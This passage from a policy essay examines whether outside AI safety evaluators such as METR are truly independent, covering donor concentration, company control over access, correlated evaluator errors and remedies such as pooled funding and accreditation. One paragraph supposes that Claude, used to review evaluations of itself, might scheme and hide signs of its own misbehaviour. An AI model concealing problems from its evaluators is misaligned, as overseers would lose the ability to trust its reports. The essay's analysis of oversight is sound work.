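If Gyges is right about the grant, METR depends on Coefficient somewhat more than its list of supporters suggests. The $10 million would be about 14 percent of the $71 million, and METR could lose that much without closing. The grant is weaker evidence of Anthropic's influence, because RAND would have had to relay the donors' wishes, and Moskovitz, the main donor, has publicly said that Anthropic should slow down.

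Gyges ranks the last objection lowest, but it may be the hardest to answer. Unlike a bank, which can't dismiss its supervisor, Anthropic can end METR's access. METR has agreed to investigate incidents in which Claude was mistakenly connected to the real internet during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic granted wide access to transcripts and allowed its employees to share confidential information. But the agreement lasts eight weeks, and METR can extend it only if Anthropic agrees, so Anthropic could let it expire even if METR found something troubling in the seventh week.

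METR had made a similar point about itself years earlier. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes it as saying that it had not intended to claim "to be providing meaningful oversight or accountability." It wanted to develop methods that governments, companies or other evaluators could use. Gyges blames METR for not correcting Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors. METR could easily have published a short correction, and its old statement doesn't replace one, because many people who heard the comparison will never have seen the statement.

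Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as a check. METR can't stop Anthropic from doing anything, but it can tell the public things that Anthropic would not have said. That is useful, but a bank supervisor can do much more.

Two days after Gyges's article, Anthropic announced its agreement with Accenture. Accenture has far more staff than METR, and they have fewer known friendships with Anthropic's researchers. But Anthropic pays Accenture, so the agreement made the financial problem worse.

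### Agreement among linked evaluators

Readers trust a conclusion more when several evaluators reach it, but how much more they should trust it depends on whether the evaluators tend to make the same mistakes. Statisticians measure this with a correlation, *r*. When *r* is 0, one evaluator's error doesn't help predict another's, and when *r* is 1, they all make the same error.

Suppose *n* equally accurate reviewers each estimate a risk, and every pair of them has errors with correlation *r*. If each error has variance σ², a measure of its typical size, the error of their average has variance

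σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of *m* fully independent reviewers would have an error variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of reviewers:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With five reviewers and a correlation of 0.5, this is 5 ÷ 3, or about 1.7. The table shows that more reviewers would hardly help.

| Correlation | Five reviewers count as | Twenty reviewers count as | Most that any number can count as |
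|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | No limit |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Nobody knows the correlation for AI evaluators. Measuring it would require many cases in which several evaluators judged the same question and the right answer later became clear. A single number would also be a simplification, because evaluators differ in skill and some pairs are much more closely linked than others.

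The correlation is probably well above zero, even if every evaluator is honest. Many of their researchers trained in the same program, work in the same office and read the same few authors. They also often use the same data. METR's main estimate of Anthropic's acceleration relied on Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI designed, so a flaw in the design could affect all three organizations' conclusions.

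The same problem affects tests. METR is well known for a graph of the length of tasks that AI models can complete with a 50 percent chance of success. In a discussion on Transformer, a critic of the graph said that other benchmarks shared too many sources of error with METR's tests to show whether its results were robust.

A recent example shows what a shared mistake might look like. Mowshowitz points out that METR's team did not expect to find much acceleration at Anthropic. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which set up the office where METR works, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR then found that the pace of progress had roughly doubled. Greenblatt's figure and METR's may not measure quite the same thing, and many people outside this circle were also surprised. But someone who asked both organizations in the summer would have heard similar, probably mistaken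 answers, and might have taken each as confirmation of the other.

METR changed its mind when it saw Anthropic's data. Shared expectations are therefore most dangerous when evidence is thin, as it usually is in AI safety.

AI models may become another source of shared error. Evaluators increasingly use them to read logs and analyze data, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of misalignment risk. If several evaluators used Claude to search for signs of misbehavior by Claude, all of their reports could omit the same problems, either because Claude failed to notice them or because it was scheming and hid them.

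When evaluators share dependencies, disagreement between them is more informative than agreement, because something must have outweighed the pull of what they have in common. If METR and Redwood disagreed about an incident, it would be worth finding out why.

An evaluator from outside the group is also unusually valuable. If all the reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, adding a sixth reviewer to the five raises the effective number of independent reviewers by about 0.05. Adding one whose errors are unrelated to theirs raises it by 1, as long as readers give that reviewer enough weight. Most of that gain disappears if the newcomer learns its methods from the others, as the European AI Office may from METR.

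## Ways to reduce shared dependence

Safety organizations can find new donors, disclose their ties and keep backups of what they use every day. Companies and governments can change how evaluators are chosen and paid. Hardly anyone has tried the more ambitious ideas, and some would only move a dependency. An evaluator with twenty donors instead of one still needs a company's permission to test that company's unreleased models.

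### More large grantmakers

Donors could build other grantmakers as large as Coefficient Giving. The essay that compared Coefficient to a monopsony argues for this, but not for shrinking Coefficient. It calls a field too concentrated when no other funder could replace a grantee's main supporter. A second large grantmaker could step in after a scandal and fund good projects that Coefficient had turned down. The essay suggests expanding existing mid-sized funds as well as starting new ones. Its writer advises wealthy donors and runs a small fund, and discloses that interest.

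Suppose a grantmaker wrongly rejects a good project 40 percent of the time. Two grantmakers that judge independently would both reject it only 16 percent of the time. But independence also helps bad projects. If each of *n* grantmakers has a 5 percent chance of backing a harmful project, the chance that at least one of them backs it is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

If each grantmaker independently has a 5 percent chance of mistakenly funding a harmful project, the chance that at least one does so is about 10 percent with two grantmakers and 54 percent with fifteen. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, because the most optimistic grantmaker can act alone. One essay suggests that a handful of professional funders could compare notes. That would help, but they may also start to share mistakes, which would remove part of the benefit of having several funders.

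Staffing is another obstacle. Coefficient is already short of people to investigate applications, and a new grantmaker might hire away the ones it has. The newcomer might also make worse grants at first, or fund work another funder had already covered. The essay proposes recruiting people from outside effective altruism, such as the many aid workers who recently lost their jobs. They would bring experience of giving money away and different views, but most would have to learn about AI.

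The hardest problem is finding the money. Few potential donors could match Good Ventures, and the essay's main candidates are the AI companies' co-founders and the OpenAI Foundation. Their money would reduce the field's dependence on the couple behind Good Ventures, but it would tie more of the field's funding to AI companies' share prices.

### Caps, matching offers and reserves

A grantee can refuse to let one donor supply more than a set share of its budget. If other donors give *X* and the cap is a fraction *c*, the largest donor can give at most

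cX / (1 − c)

With a cap of 80 percent, for example, that is four times as much as everyone else gives.

Capping one donor's share of funding is expensive for organizations with few other donors. Epoch AI lists about $2.2 million from donors other than Coefficient since 2022. A cap of one-half would have limited Coefficient to the same amount, leaving Epoch with about $4.4 million in listed donations instead of $50 million. Contract income would have replaced some of the lost money, but Epoch would still have been much smaller. A cap that tightens over several years seems more practical because it gives the grantee time to find other donors.

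Matching offers can help attract outside donors. Coefficient Giving also tells these donors that it can usually recommend grants two to five times as cost-effective as the last ones Good Ventures would fund, partly because some good projects fall outside Good Ventures' scope.

Other remedies are meant to give an organization time to adjust if it loses a donor. A multi-year grant helps if the donor changes its mind, but not if the donor goes bankrupt, as FTX's grantees found. Reserves help in both cases.

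An endowment is a fund whose investment returns can cover an organization's annual budget. If it pays out 4 percent a year, it has to be 25 times that budget, so an evaluator that spends $20 million a year would need $500 million. That is half of what the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* expects Coefficient to give the whole field in 2026. Donors who expect dangerous AI within a few years would probably rather spend the money now. An endowed evaluator could also become complacent without losing any income.

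### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

Gujarat's experiment suggests that auditors report more truthfully when the companies they audit neither choose nor pay them. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a similar arrangement for AI. Companies would pay about 0.05 percent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which would select and pay assessors. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, rotate assessors among companies, and give assessors a protected way to report interference.

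At the levels of capital spending that Koivula and Tlaie used, each company would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million a year. If six companies paid $50 million each, the fund would have $300 million, over three times the combined budget of the British and American government testers. But the contributions would shrink if AI investment fell, at the same time as evaluators' donors were losing money on their AI shares. METR refuses money from AI companies, so it would have to decide whether that included money from the fund.

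The AI Safety Fund, which pools company and philanthropic money to pay for research, is a partial precedent. The independent Meridian Institute managed it at first. The fund shows that rival companies will pay into a shared fund, but not that they would let its managers decide who inspects them.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to companies. Companies would fund it through an opt-in fee. This makes the plan easier for them to accept, but a company that feared a tough auditor might stay out. The proposal warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent of politics, which could also affect the clearinghouse.

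The most detailed plan for AI auditing comes from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, launched in January 2026. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to pay auditors. The last column of the table adds the main difficulty with each.

| Who pays | Why it might work | Difficulty |
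|---|---|---|
| Insurers | They lose money if they underestimate a risk | A catastrophe could cost far more than any policy covers |
| A pool run by a regulator | A company can't reward a friendly auditor | The government may have its own quarrel with a company |
| Business customers in sensitive industries | They need products they can trust | They may care little about models used only inside an AI company |
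| A levy on the industry | A small levy could pay for many more audits | Companies may gain influence over whoever collects it |

Brundage and colleagues recommended none of these, because there was too little evidence on how well they work. They wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026, before the industry grew used to company-paid audits. That now looks unlikely, since the six companies in the White House accord are hiring their own auditors this month.

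A fixed fee is easier to introduce. It stops a company from paying more for a more favorable verdict, but the evaluator keeps more of the money if it does less work, so someone has to check the quality of the evaluation.

One way to check is for a second team to repeat some assessments, with the same access as the first. If an outside body had given each of seven METR assessments of Anthropic a one-in-five chance of being repeated, the chance of repeating at least one would have been

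1 − 0.8⁷ ≈ 0.79

The threat of a repeat assessment might by itself make evaluators more careful. But repeating the whole November assessment would have taken about another 137 person-days, and Anthropic would have had to share confidential information with more people. No AI company is known to allow such repeats routinely. A second team drawn from METR's friends and former colleagues might also make the same mistakes as METR.

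### Standards and accreditation

Brundage and colleagues describe four "AI Assurance Levels" for how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues think current audits reach the lowest level at best, and recommend that the leading companies move to the next one soon. The two highest levels aren't yet feasible.

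The paper also recommends that lead auditors own no shares directly in the companies they audit, and that audit firms avoid depending on any one client. Other industries typically limit a single client to 10 or 15 percent of a firm's fees. Even an auditor that divided its work equally among the six companies in the White House accord, with no other clients, would get about 17 percent of its income from each, which exceeds both limits. The paper acknowledges that AI may need a higher threshold.

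To enforce such rules, Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors," modeled on the board that oversees American accounting firms. It would accredit evaluators, inspect their work and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. Several governments could appoint its members so that none controlled it alone. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) also asks who audits the auditors under the White House accord. The question is a good one, although she runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would probably benefit from an accreditation rule.

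Many of the people writing these standards would also have to meet them. Staff from METR, Apollo Research, Epoch AI and SaferAI helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*, although they did not sign on their employers' behalf. METR and AVERI also helped found the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organizations that produced an early standard for outside evaluations, AEF-1. Excluding evaluators would be foolish because they know which terms matter, but they could write rules that suit existing evaluators and make it harder for outsiders to enter. Brundage and colleagues want the oversight board to have substantial representation from outside both the AI and auditing industries, which would reduce this risk.

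Governments are also developing guidance for outside evaluators. In July 2026, NAAIMES, a network of public AI bodies with ten members, including the UK, the US and the EU, published best practices (NAAIMES, 2026). Voluntary guidance is quick to produce, but a company can still choose an evaluator that ignores it.

Even a compulsory audit can achieve little if it is too narrow. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have had little effect on employers. A narrow AI audit could likewise produce a reassuring certificate while missing the greatest danger.

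### Legal access and the bank examiner comparison

Funding and standards won't help an evaluator without access to models. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) describes a Massachusetts proposal that would give independent organizations advance access to models and the power to question companies. They could make recommendations but would not necessarily be able to enforce them. Under Europe's voluntary code of practice, developers of the riskiest models should give outside evaluators free access (Fortune, 2026). A company that has signed the code owes this access to qualified evaluators whether or not it likes them, so they depend less on its goodwill.

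Evaluators also need a right to publish. Brundage and colleagues propose that the company's board, and sometimes regulators, see the whole audit, while the public gets a summary that the auditor confirms is fair. An arbitrator could settle disputes over redactions, and might have restored some of the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's November assessment or confirmed that it had to stay secret. But arbitration would take time, and the arbitrator would need to understand both AI research and the company's commercial secrets.

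Dario Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. The largest American banks have federal examiners on site, but those examiners are in a much stronger position than METR.

| | Bank examiners | METR's team at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who sends them | A federal regulator | METR, by agreement with Anthropic |
| Whether the company can end it | No | Yes |
| Power to force a change | Their agency has it | None |
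| Who pays | Often the banks, through fees to the agency | METR's donors |
| What the public learns | Usually very little | METR's conclusions, with some redactions |
| Taking a job at the company | Senior examiners must wait a year | No law prevents it |

Banks pay fees that fund some of their regulators, which suggests that industry money is less dangerous when the company can't dismiss the inspector. It also helps if the company can't choose the inspector. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide changed its type of charter, which moved it to a regulator that many people considered more lenient and that Congress later abolished.

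Legal power doesn't guarantee good supervision. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's review found that its own supervisors had not fully understood the bank's weaknesses and had been too slow to make it fix the ones they found. AI evaluators have a harder job, because they have no equivalent of a bank's accounts or its record of bad loans.

Copying bank supervision completely would also have a drawback, because examiners usually keep their findings secret, partly to avoid frightening depositors. METR has less power than bank examiners but tells the public more. An AI regulator could both enter a company without its consent and publish what it safely can.

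### Registers of funding and relationships

A register lets readers take account of a conflict of interest, though it doesn't remove the conflict. Combining several registers could also reveal that organizations that list different donors depend on the same source. Epoch AI, MATS and METR already publish useful records.

| Organization | What it publishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Dates and amounts of most donations over $70,000, and a list of clients | What clients paid, some contracts under $30,000, and which AI stocks it owns |
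| MATS | Dates and amounts of cash donations, including small ones, with some intermediaries and computing gifts | The original donors behind some funds, and the value of one computing gift |
| METR | Names of major supporters, a conflict of interest policy, and disclosures in its assessments | How much each supporter gives, and the value of its free tokens |

Epoch's client list includes METR, for which it worked on a software engineering benchmark in 2025, and a reader comparing the two organizations' conclusions might want to know that. MATS lists $50,000 from Schwab Charitable and $44,000 from Vanguard Charitable, both of which provide donor-advised funds. If one Anthropic investor gave to three organizations through three such funds, each organization's register would name a different fund. A better register would record the original source of the money, at least by industry, even if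 the donor stayed anonymous.

AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, but its checklist covers staff employment with the company or a direct competitor only at the time of the evaluation. Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that this misses someone who has just left the company or has a job offer from it. By comparison, the journal PNAS asks about competing interests from the previous four years.

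One of the evaluators on METR's November assessment, for example, was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR disclosed this, but readers who looked only at the checklist would have missed it, because METR correctly answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman also notes that OpenAI chose Goodfire as an embedded assessor in November 2026, although Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. If Anthropic still owns its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not clearly forbid the arrangement. The standard doesn't require evaluators to disclose their donors' stakes in AI companies.

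These gaps would take little effort to close. Evaluators could add questions about past jobs, current job discussions and each donor's share of funding, and use the same form for every assessment. They could also record the subject of each redaction and the company's reason for it.

Disclosure is politically risky, though, because an organization that publishes more gives its critics more to use. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) used public records to map ties among AI companies, charities and evaluators, and argued that the evaluators may only appear independent. If readers treat every disclosed tie as proof of capture, organizations will have a reason to disclose less.

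### Backups for daily operations

A small group can ask for an exit clause before signing with a fiscal sponsor. The clause should state how much notice each side must give, who owns the group's work, and how quickly the sponsor must transfer the remaining money to another charity. Adding the clause costs little, and MATS's departure from its sponsor shows that a transfer can go smoothly. But the clause can't recover money that a failing sponsor has already spent.

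Separate accounts make it easier to tell whose money is whose, though they may not protect a project that is legally part of its sponsor. Donors can also limit the loss from a sponsor's failure by paying in installments. If a donor pays a $1 million grant in quarterly installments over a year, the sponsor never needs to hold more than about $250,000 of it. But a group is better protected from its donor's bankruptcy if it receives the whole grant in advance, so it has to decide whether its donor or its sponsor is more likely to fail.

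A group can depend less on one computing supplier by writing its software to run on two suppliers' machines and keeping a small account with each. This takes some engineering time and protects against outages, suspended accounts and the loss of donated computing, but it can't replace a model that only one company has.

Evaluators can also leave copies of their tests, grading software and past results with another organization. If METR closed, a successor could continue its measurements. The main danger is a leak. A company might train its model on leaked questions, and biological tests can contain dangerous information. Encrypting the copies and splitting the key between two organizations would reduce this danger but make the copies slower to use in an emergency.

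Publishing more of the evidence is another kind of backup. Cotra points out that it would also help AI companies learn from one another, since legal and social barriers make it hard for competitors to share detailed information privately. Evaluators still have to withhold trade secrets and anything that would make their tests useless if published.

### What independence costs

METR refuses gifts from AI company employees, while AVERI accepts them. AVERI's first $7.5 million included such gifts, and The Decoder quotes Brundage as saying that these donors "know where the bodies are buried." AVERI, which is designing safeguards for auditors, also receives money from Coefficient, which funds many organizations that those safeguards would cover. Without money from these two sources, AVERI would be more independent but smaller.

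An evaluator that keeps its distance from companies knows less about their internal systems. To retain some of that knowledge, Brundage and colleagues would let people who have recently left a company do narrow technical tasks on an audit without leading it.

Adding evaluators can also make scrutiny worse if each becomes too weak. Suppose one strong evaluator has an 80 percent chance of finding a serious flaw, and a weak one has a 30 percent chance. Three weak evaluators working independently would find the flaw with probability

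1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66

It would take five weaker evaluators to do slightly better than the strong one, at 0.83, and more if they tended to miss the same flaws. Having several evaluators still has an advantage, because a company can't silence all of them by ending one agreement. The best arrangement is probably a few strong evaluators with separate donors.

There may not yet be enough people to staff new organizations. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January that only a few hundred people worldwide, including government staff, worked full-time on evaluating frontier AI safety. New organizations would at first have to hire many of these same people, and Irwin reports that training more could take longer than many supporters of independent auditing expect.
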